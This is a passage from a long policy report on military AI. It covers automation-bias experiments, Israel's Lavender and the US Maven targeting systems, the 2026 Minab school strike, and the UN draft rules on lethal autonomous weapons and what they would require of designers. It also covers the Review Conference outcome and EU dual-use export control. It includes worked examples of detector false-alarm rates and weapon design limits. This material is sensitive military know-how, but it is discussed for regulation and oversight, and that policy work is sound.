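They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the civilians. That figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with. Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that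 the crew overrode the system.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which mark it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, accuracy was 72 per cent before the robot's input and 54 per cent after it disagreed.

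One likely reason for the gap between the two tasks is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a shaky memory to compare with the robot's opinion once the mark had vanished. An operator who sees only the targeting system's summary is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced.

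Other research has found less of a problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when collateral damage would be high. Giving them more detail closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

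Some apparent deference to machines may just be deference to advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When advised to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their judgement, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. All but two of those 30 changed it again when the adviser recommended the opposite.

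These percentages come from laboratories and can't be taken as error rates for war. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, suggests that participants may agree with an AI more readily because mistakes have no consequences for them. Combat gives people a reason to be careful, but it also brings fear, orders from above, enemy deception and exhaustion. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired people searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms.

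Experimenters also make the automated advice wrong often enough to measure how people respond to errors, whereas an operator may see months of good recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable system could therefore leave its users less prepared for its mistakes.

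The West Point experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice. The supervisor of a human-on-the-loop weapon can also fail by doing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The automated tracking and identification had failed, and the organisation's practice was to default to the automatic settings.

### Lavender and Maven

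Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System only recommend targets, so neither is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. They are still relevant to meaningful human control because they provide evidence of how people approve targets in war. A government that defends a weapon on the grounds that a person approves or supervises its attacks is relying on that person to check them.

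In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that software called Lavender had marked people in Gaza for attack as suspected militants. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Abraham and Human Rights Watch, describes officers approving the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic (according to Abraham, that the target was a man) and did not examine why the software had picked that person. If so, the officers lacked time, independent information and an understanding of the system's errors.

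The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the claim that operators had only seconds "was likely incorrect". In their view, the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept. If so, the problem would lie in the commanders' standard, because an officer can carefully check each case against a low standard for treating someone as a militant and still approve many mistakes.

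There is less dispute about what Maven does. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and generates courses of action. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven had earlier let twenty people in a US Army corps do work that took more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

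In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported for Newsweek that the United States and Israel, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. That averages about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel and planners had chosen some targets long before, so people may have had longer than that to make each decision. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, so "mistakes will be made".

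There is little evidence on Maven's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven was the cause, because the number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm.

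### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ on the role software played.

O'Connor summarises several news reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus nevertheless believes that a person made the final decision, according to the EconoTimes headline. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software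 was at fault.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) is the fullest version of the opposing case. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, say that the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which was probably on a target list that US analysts had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare recent images with old ones to notice the change. Albergotti thinks AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

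The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected.

No account of the Minab attack describes a machine acting without human approval, and in all of them the intelligence was out of date. If Maven did recommend the site from the old records, a reviewer who checked the recommendation against those records would have found that it matched. Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to consult other sources. Minab is therefore weak evidence that people defer to software, but better evidence that their approval is worth little without independent information.

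People also need to find out about a system's mistakes before they can learn to expect them. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that military leaders had held off for months on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

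### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is nominally in charge of an automated system and takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the system and the organisations that built and bought it.

An operator in a targeting cell could be held responsible for a bad strike they had little ability to prevent, even if no one intended this. Senior officers and contractors decide how many targets the operator must review, what the screen displays and how old the data may be. After a bad strike, investigators look for the last person who could have stopped it and find the operator's approval on record. This breaks the design rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that a person's responsibility should not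 exceed their ability. Because the operator is held responsible, the people who could change the workload or the data have less reason to do so.

Commanders can also shift blame to the AI. A writer for West Point's Modern War Institute notes that a commander who trusts their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. The law has yet to resolve either case. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, finds that the country's targeting doctrine does not settle what standard to apply to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. In its response to Minab, Human Rights Watch (2026) focused on the US military as a whole rather than on the operator or the machine, saying that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not done so.

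Defenders of human approval reply that these problems come from badly run systems, and that better interfaces, training and staffing can restore control. Some evidence supports the first two. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles using an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. They used it more accurately when the display explained how it had reached its recommendation, but adding its confidence in each answer did not help. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training.

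Simply warning people that an AI can be wrong seems to help less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on one kind of image. In the first phase, participants who had been warned got 32 per cent of those images wrong, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not and 4 per cent for people working without the AI. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when the rates were 15 and 24 per cent. Designers can also make operators decide before they see the recommendation. Early evidence suggests that this reduces over-reliance, although most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the AI after deciding first.

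An interface can prevent mistakes by removing choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) examines this with a simulated AI that greys out the actions it classes as unsafe, leaving a human overseer with six, four, two or one to choose from. Removing options may reduce accidents, but an overseer with only one option has hardly made a decision they could be held responsible for.

Staffing is the hardest part of putting human control into practice, because armies buy these systems largely to do more with fewer people. If twenty people can do the work of two thousand, an army could assign some of the people this frees up to check targets against separate sources, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the system.

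Armies could also test whether their operators are in control. During exercises run at the pace of a real campaign, they could add targets they know to be wrong to the queue and count how many the operators refuse. A low count would be a reason to slow the queue or add reviewers. Commanders who went ahead without doing either would find it harder to blame an operator for approving a wrong target.

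## What the draft international rules would require of designers

Many of the measures that governments have discussed in Geneva address states, but engineers would have to do much of the work of implementing them. For example, an officer can't confine a weapon to one valley unless somebody has designed it to stay within set boundaries.

The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five versions of the group's text from the last year: working texts dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September, and the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September. The December text has most of the clauses that matter to a designer. Its central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the amount of control depends on the circumstances, and it lists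 measures by which states "should" provide it. States must take these measures into account when they design and develop the weapons as well as when they use them.

### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Under the December text, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects. One way to do this is to limit the attacks the weapon can make on its own, by type of target, duration, area and number. Each limit takes some engineering, although it may look like just a setting that an officer fills in before launch.

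A limit on target types requires a detector that can reject objects outside its trained classes. An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of those classes, so a network trained on launchers, tanks and lorries may well classify a combine harvester as a launcher. Designers would have to add a "none of these" result, make holding fire the default, and test both with objects that were not in the training data. They would also have to write down what each class covers, including whether a burnt-out launcher still counts.

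To stay within an area limit, a weapon must track its own position. Without satellite positioning, the error in an aircraft's position estimate tends to grow as it flies. If the estimate may be off by 300 metres, the aircraft should treat the boundary as 300 metres closer. The engineer has to measure how fast the error grows and decide when it is too large for the weapon to continue attacking.

To limit a mission's duration, designers need a timer that ends it, because a battery that usually lasts forty minutes may last an hour in a tailwind. Counting attacks is trivial for a munition that destroys itself on its first strike, but hard for a swarm. If ten aircraft share a limit of five strikes and lose contact with one another, they may exceed it because none has a current count of the others' strikes. Designers can avoid this by allotting strikes to particular aircraft before launch, but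 some strikes will go unused because the aircraft assigned them never find a target.

Under the December text, states were also asked to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC reads this as limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature. On that reading, designers would have to exclude buses and bridges from target profiles, even when an army is using them. Even with this restriction, a detector could mistake a lorry for a launcher.

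### Four launchers among 400 vehicles

A made-up case shows how much these limits can matter. A munition system searches an area with 4 rocket launchers and 400 civilian vehicles and attacks everything its detector flags. The detector finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles. On average, the system makes 3.8 correct strikes (4 × 0.95) and 2 wrong ones (400 × 0.005), so about a third of its strikes hit civilian vehicles.

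A detector that correctly ignores 99.5 per cent of civilian traffic sounds safe. It does so badly here because there are a hundred civilian vehicles for every launcher. The wrong share is

wrong share = (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate) ÷ (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate + launchers × detection rate)

and a commander can change the number of civilian vehicles without touching the software. Suppose the traffic is spread evenly and the users draw a smaller area that still contains all four launchers:

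| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 400 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 34% | 87% |
| A quarter | 100 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 12% | 39% |
| A tenth | 40 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 18% |

The last column assumes that the detector's errors on different vehicles are independent.

The improvement depends on knowing roughly where the launchers are. If two of the four launchers are outside the quarter the users choose, they can expect 1.9 correct strikes and 0.5 wrong ones, and the share of wrong strikes rises back to 21 per cent. If all four are outside it, every strike is wrong. A small area therefore makes an autonomous search much less risky, but choosing it requires intelligence that the search was partly meant to replace.

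Running the system for longer has much the same effect as enlarging its area. If another 400 civilian vehicles pass through during a second hour and no new launchers arrive, the system makes about four wrong strikes in all, slightly more than the number of correct ones. A cap on the number of strikes limits the total damage but does little to reduce the chance that a given strike is wrong. If the system meets vehicles in random order and must stop after one strike, that strike still has about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

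The designer can also require a closer match before the weapon attacks. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts detection to 80 per cent and false alarms to 0.1 per cent. Over the whole area, the weapon then makes 3.2 correct strikes and 0.4 wrong ones, so 11 per cent of its strikes are wrong. That is about the same share as when it searches only a quarter of the area. The stricter threshold doesn't require knowing where the launchers are, but more of them survive.

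An engineer would have to report the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold and specify the unit each rate applies to. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per vehicle is very different from 0.5 per cent per image, because a circling aircraft may photograph the same vehicle hundreds of times. The December text contains no maximum for the share of wrong strikes. An officer would still have to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, but could use an estimate of how many civilian vehicles the weapon was likely to hit.

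### Parameters the weapon may not change

States should also ensure that the weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. The obvious way to comply is to freeze the neural network before launch, store those parameters where the rest of the software cannot overwrite them, and check before each attack that neither has changed.

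Functions that adapt as part of their normal work are harder to judge. Some trackers update their model of a target's appearance as it turns or drives into shade, which is machine learning in real time. This seems harmless while the tracker stays on the launcher that the weapon selected, but if it gradually learns the appearance of a lorry beside the launcher, it has in effect changed the target. Software that relaxes the match threshold in poor light is easier to judge. If that raises the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the expected number of wrong strikes in the example doubles to four.

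"Significantly" leaves all of this open to argument. In September the Chair switched to "material" throughout the text because words like "substantially" were ambiguous, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is not much clearer. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, including self-protection and navigation. Designers could comply with either wording by listing every quantity the software may alter in flight, with the range for each, and testing the weapon at the ends of those ranges. The uncrewed ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues, which exceeded its detour limit, would fail such a test.

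### Stopping the weapon

The December text calls for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner" and/or that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link could comply by having a timer that deactivates it, even though nobody could deactivate it remotely.

If the weapon has a link to a supervisor, the designer has to measure whether a stop command arrives in time. Suppose the final dive lasts eight seconds. The supervisor takes five seconds to recognise a school bus and press the button, and the link and the weapon's computer take two more. The aircraft then has one second to swerve. The designer must also choose what the weapon does when it loses the link, and make it authenticate stop commands so that the enemy can't send a false one.

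The same treaty already sets numerical limits for older weapons. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines allows no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A manufacturer can test a batch of mines against those figures, but has no such figure for testing whether an autonomous weapon meets the "timely" requirement.

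### Tests, data and operators

Under the December text, states should make sure that people understand the weapons' capabilities and limits, through testing that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The July version called for environments that were variable as well as realistic, according to the ICRC. A United Nations transcript shows that a delegate argued in one of the group's sessions that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat because systems have cognitive limits and may have algorithmic bias.

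Testing realistically for a rare error takes a lot of vehicles. A tester would have to show the detector about 600 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.5 per cent. Measuring a rate of about 0.5 per cent to within 0.2 percentage points takes nearly 5,000. Hundreds of pictures of the same van don't count as hundreds of vehicles, and a result from a dry summer may not hold in snow. Maven's poor results in bad weather suggest how misleading a single average can be. Simulation can supply more vehicles and more weather, but only with the kinds of clutter and deception that its programmers thought to include.

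Under the text, states should also prevent and reduce bias, "including bias in data sets". An average error rate can hide such bias. Suppose 40 of the 400 civilian vehicles are farm trucks carrying long pipes, and the detector wrongly flags 4 per cent of them but only about 0.1 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.5 per cent, yet four in five wrong strikes hit farm trucks. To detect this, engineers would have to report errors separately for each kind of vehicle, region, season and sensor. They would also have to record where the training images came from and what they left out.

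The clause on automation bias is harder to turn into a specification because the bias arises from how the operator and the machine interact. A designer can display the sensor image and the reason for an alert beside the machine's output, then test operators with planted wrong targets. A weapon with no communications link has no operator to test, but the same bias can still affect the officer who plans the mission, who may trust a quoted false-alarm rate without asking where the tests took place.

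States must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. In practice, the weapon would have to log the image, the match score, the threshold, the software version and the limits in force at each strike. A loitering munition destroys its own log when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the record before impact. Otherwise, investigators would have only its launch settings and the damage at the site.

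### Legal review and the Pentagon's procedure

Under the draft rules, states should review whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. This closely follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol already binds its parties, but Türkiye and the United States are among the states that have not joined it.

A legal review at the study stage can catch an unlawful purpose, such as a target profile that fits anyone carrying a bag. Lawyers can judge little about reliability at that stage because there is nothing to test yet, so they would need to review the weapon again when engineers have error rates, known failures and a description of the conditions in which both apply.

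The December text also asks for a review of any modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and attacks targets. Retraining the network can easily have such an effect, even when the surrounding code stays the same. An army that retrains every week to keep up with enemy camouflage could hardly hold a full legal review each time. It could instead have lawyers approve the retraining process and a fixed set of tests that each new version must pass, then consult them again when a version fails or the weapon will be used somewhere new.

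Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) objects to these measures remaining optional. The campaign wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of the section on reviews and testing, because it thinks the measures should be obligations themselves.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets out a more definite procedure. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. After software changes, they must test again to confirm that the safety features still work. The procedure exempts several categories of weapon, including some supervised defences against missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive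 the senior review for urgent military need.

The directive shows that a military can build such checks into its development schedule and that a government can easily change them. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days, and the new version had not appeared by late September, according to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

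### What changed between December and September

The December text does not require a weapon to be predictable or explainable, but it prohibits using one whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The July draft added a clause that the ICRC describes as requiring "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability". That draft also dropped the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC asked governments to restore.

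Engineers would have to meet each of these requirements in a different way. A weapon is predictable if its error rates in the field match those in its tests, so the detector in the example could be perfectly predictable and still hit two civilian vehicles. Traceability means being able to connect a strike to the data, software and decisions behind it. Explainability means being able to show why the network flagged a particular vehicle, and current methods meet this requirement least well. They can produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most, which may reveal that the network is relying on churned mud rather than the launcher, but a sensible-looking map doesn't prove that the network has no such fault.

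On 3 September the Chair told delegates that some of them did not think the terms in this clause were agreed or had a shared meaning. He kept the terms, tried to clarify them, and softened a related duty. States would no longer have to ensure that people understood the weapon, only that it "can be understood", which an engineer could achieve by writing a good manual even if nobody read it.

The Chair also deleted a paragraph from the December text under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Switzerland warned that any further dilution could jeopardize the whole package.

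Yu, summarising a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, writes that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and made further cuts. They reportedly removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, along with provisions on ethical considerations and on human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. Austria later complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming the countries, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

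The Chair's summary of the final report to a preparatory meeting refers to a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects, but not to predictability or explainability. The accounts by the Chair, Austria and Yu also give no sign that the ICRC's military-objectives limit was restored. For designers, the loss of predictability and explainability matters less in practice than it appears to, because anticipating a weapon's effects requires some idea of its error rates. But a manufacturer could now more easily argue that a general statement about effects is enough and that it needn't explain individual mistakes.

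The final report also widened the definition of an autonomous weapon in a way that could affect component makers. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", where a June draft had called the components "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies a missile battery with data. The battery can fire without the station, so the station probably would not count as functionally integrated, but the two may well operate together. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this and thinks that sensors and analysis software might now need legal review simply because they could contribute to an autonomous attack.

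### The November Review Conference

The final report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Human Rights Watch considered the final report a sufficient basis for these negotiations, although it thought the text did not reflect all of the experts' progress.

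Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). On Saturday 21 November the conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The legal news site Jurist reports that the group has 2027 and 2028 to do so, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

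The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia's position, set out in September, is that humanitarian law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form, and it thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever the weapon, but many of the disputed clauses dealt with practical matters that existing law does not specify, such as how a manufacturer should test a detector, when to repeat a review and what to log.

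Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few opponents blocked it. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant step forward".

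The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In August it had urged governments to start from the draft text and strengthen it on two points. The first was the limit to objectives that are military by nature. The second was a prohibition on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would get hold of them.

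This ban would be easier to check than most of the design clauses, because an inspector could look for "person" among the classes that can trigger an attack without deciding what error rate is tolerable. The wording seems to let designers detect people in order to hold fire, since a reason to abort is not a target profile. But turning an anti-vehicle weapon into an anti-personnel one may take little more than adding a class to its software, so inspectors would have to check the version that an army actually loads.

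### The case for more technical rules

Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that diplomats have been regulating too broad a category. They focus on autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, which they say bring risks that older autonomous weapons did not, including unexpected escalation, unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings and the erosion of human oversight. They think these risks threaten both military effectiveness and the openness of AI research. They argue that high-level policy alone cannot deal with the risks, because they come from how the models behave. They want regulators to define the weapons by that behaviour and AI researchers to take part from the drafting of the rules onwards.

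There is a strong case for technically informed rules on reliability. A pressure plate works much the same on any road, whereas a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the season or the local make of lorry. A rule that requires only "testing" misses this, so a technically informed rule would require makers to report separate error rates for each condition, test again after retraining, and state where the results stop applying.

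The separate category is less convincing. Limits on area and time help for the same reason whether the weapon uses a neural network or compares radar signals with a library, as the Harpy does. If the main rules covered only modern AI, manufacturers would have a reason to argue that their software was something else. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. It would be simpler to keep a broad definition and add duties for any component that learns from data.

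Simmons-Edler and colleagues also name risks that do not come from model behaviour. Two weapons could each pass their tests and still escalate a crisis when they meet, because they react to each other faster than any officer can intervene. Testing one weapon at a time would not reveal this risk. Real human oversight also depends heavily on staffing and workload, which an experienced targeting officer may understand better than a machine-learning researcher.

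A lack of technical knowledge may not be what held the rules back. The expert group's mandate already called for technological expertise, and a clause on predictability and explainability got as far as the September draft. If the Washington Post's account is right, the wording on predictability was dropped because two governments with large teams of lawyers wanted it removed. Better advice from researchers would not have changed those governments' interests, but it might have made the clause harder to dismiss as vague, and it could do so in 2027 and 2028. The mine protocol's failure rates show that parties to this treaty can agree on numbers, though a timer is much easier to specify than a detector whose errors depend on where an army uses it.

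### Whether the rules would reach a civilian laboratory

Even a binding version would place its main duties on states and the people who use the weapons. A university group that publishes a better vehicle detector has not developed an autonomous weapon, and the December text would not require the group to test for military use, hold a legal review or keep its code private. The duty to consider the rules in "design, development, and use" applies to the weapons. The deleted paragraph on manufacture also concerned complete weapon systems.

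To remove any doubt about this, Türkiye declared in September that nothing in the final report should affect legitimate research and development or require anyone to share source code or training data. This is one government's reading, and it suits a country with a growing drone industry, but it fits the text. Although Sari's worry about loosely connected components counts against that reading, it concerns equipment that feeds a real targeting network, and a published algorithm is still several steps from being such equipment.

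If a defence ministry pays a university to adapt the university's detector to a munition's infrared camera, the project is part of the study or development of a weapon, and the state should review it. The researchers would probably have to supply their training data records, error rates and known failures, because the ministry's lawyers could not produce these. The obligation would still fall on the ministry, which could pass it on through the contract. Export controls are a separate body of law and can bind a laboratory directly.

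A company that downloads the open detector and puts it in a weapon falls between these cases. It would have to account for biased training data that it did not collect and may know little about. If the laboratory published a record of where its images came from and where the detector fails, the company could test those weaknesses first. Otherwise, it would have to find the weaknesses itself or retrain the network on images it knew. Either way, the draft rules would not require the company to tell the laboratory what it had built.

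## What counts as dual-use research

A traffic laboratory that publishes a vehicle detector would have no duties under the draft weapons rules, but many people would call its work dual-use research. They could mean several things by that.

Research is dual-use in the narrow sense if it has both civilian and military uses, and in the broad sense if people could use it for harm as well as good. The broad sense concerns misuse, which is harmful use that the researchers did not intend, whether or not an army is involved. Military research is work that a defence ministry, armed force or arms company commissions for its own purposes. Export law also has a list of "dual-use items", and a machine, program or piece of technical knowledge counts as one if it meets the specifications on that list.

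The answers to these questions often differ for the same project. An army may commission a trial of a treatment for gunners' hearing loss, but such research would be hard to misuse. Fraudsters can misuse a program that imitates voices, whether or not any army wants it. A camera that photographs crops in several wavelengths may need an export licence even if no army is involved. The traffic detector has obvious military uses and is open to misuse, but no army commissioned it and it is probably not on the export list. A contract usually shows who commissioned a project, and measurements show whether an item meets an entry on the list. Military use and misuse are harder to judge because they depend on what people outside the project may do later.

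Specialists don't agree on a definition either. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) uses the broad sense. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of language technology, counts only malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. That excludes a translation program that reproduces sexist stereotypes, because nobody is misusing it. The study also excludes most force that those in power regard as justified, so an army's lawful use of the traffic detector might not count, although it is a standard example of dual use in the narrow sense. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel (2024) holds that something designed for a military purpose is not dual-use as such, though civilians may later find a use for it.

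### Export control in the laboratory

The EU controls exports of dual-use items under Regulation 2021/821. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) advises research organisations to compare their equipment, software and technical data with the list in the regulation's first annex. The entries set technical limits. One covers chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a rate above 65 million samples a second. A document on how to reach that speed, but not that resolution, falls outside the control. The researchers' motives, funder and partners make no difference at this stage, although the authorities consider the recipient and the intended use when deciding whether to grant a licence.

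Exporting includes emailing a file to someone outside the EU or putting it where people there can open it. A visiting researcher from outside the EU can generally work with a listed item in the laboratory without a licence, but needs one to take it home. Items specially designed or modified for military use are on a separate list, and each member state controls their export itself.

The list covers little modern AI. For artificial intelligence and machine learning, the Commission's guidance mentions only neural-network chips and neural computers, which are hardware. The guidance is based on the 2020 list, but Hähnel noted in 2024 that AI technologies were still missing. A new version took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, by the export-software company AEB, lists additions such as chip-making equipment and some information-security libraries, but no methods for computer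 vision or robot learning. A laboratory can still need a licence for code designed or modified for a listed item, such as certain drones.

A catch-all clause covers some exports of unlisted items. Under Article 4, authorities can require a licence if they suspect that an item will contribute to weapons of mass destruction or have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 5 sets a similar rule for covert-surveillance tools that may be used for repression, and Article 9 lets member states add controls for public security or human rights. So the traffic laboratory might need a licence to send its detector to an institute that works for the army of a country under embargo, even if it could send the same file to a Brazilian university without one.

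The regulation exempts technology that results from basic scientific research, which it defines as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". To apply this definition, the European Commission suggests using the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, levels 3 and 4 need case-by-case judgement, and anything higher does not qualify. Industry funding is a sign that the work may not be basic, especially if the sponsor can review papers before publication. The exemption applies to technical knowledge, not to equipment or software, so it is less useful to a robotics group whose main output is code.

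Listed software and knowledge that are already public are also exempt. The exemption doesn't cover first publication, so a laboratory that publicly uploads unpublished listed code may break the law. Usually only a few passages of a paper would match an entry on the list, and the researchers can remove them, restrict access to them or apply for a licence.

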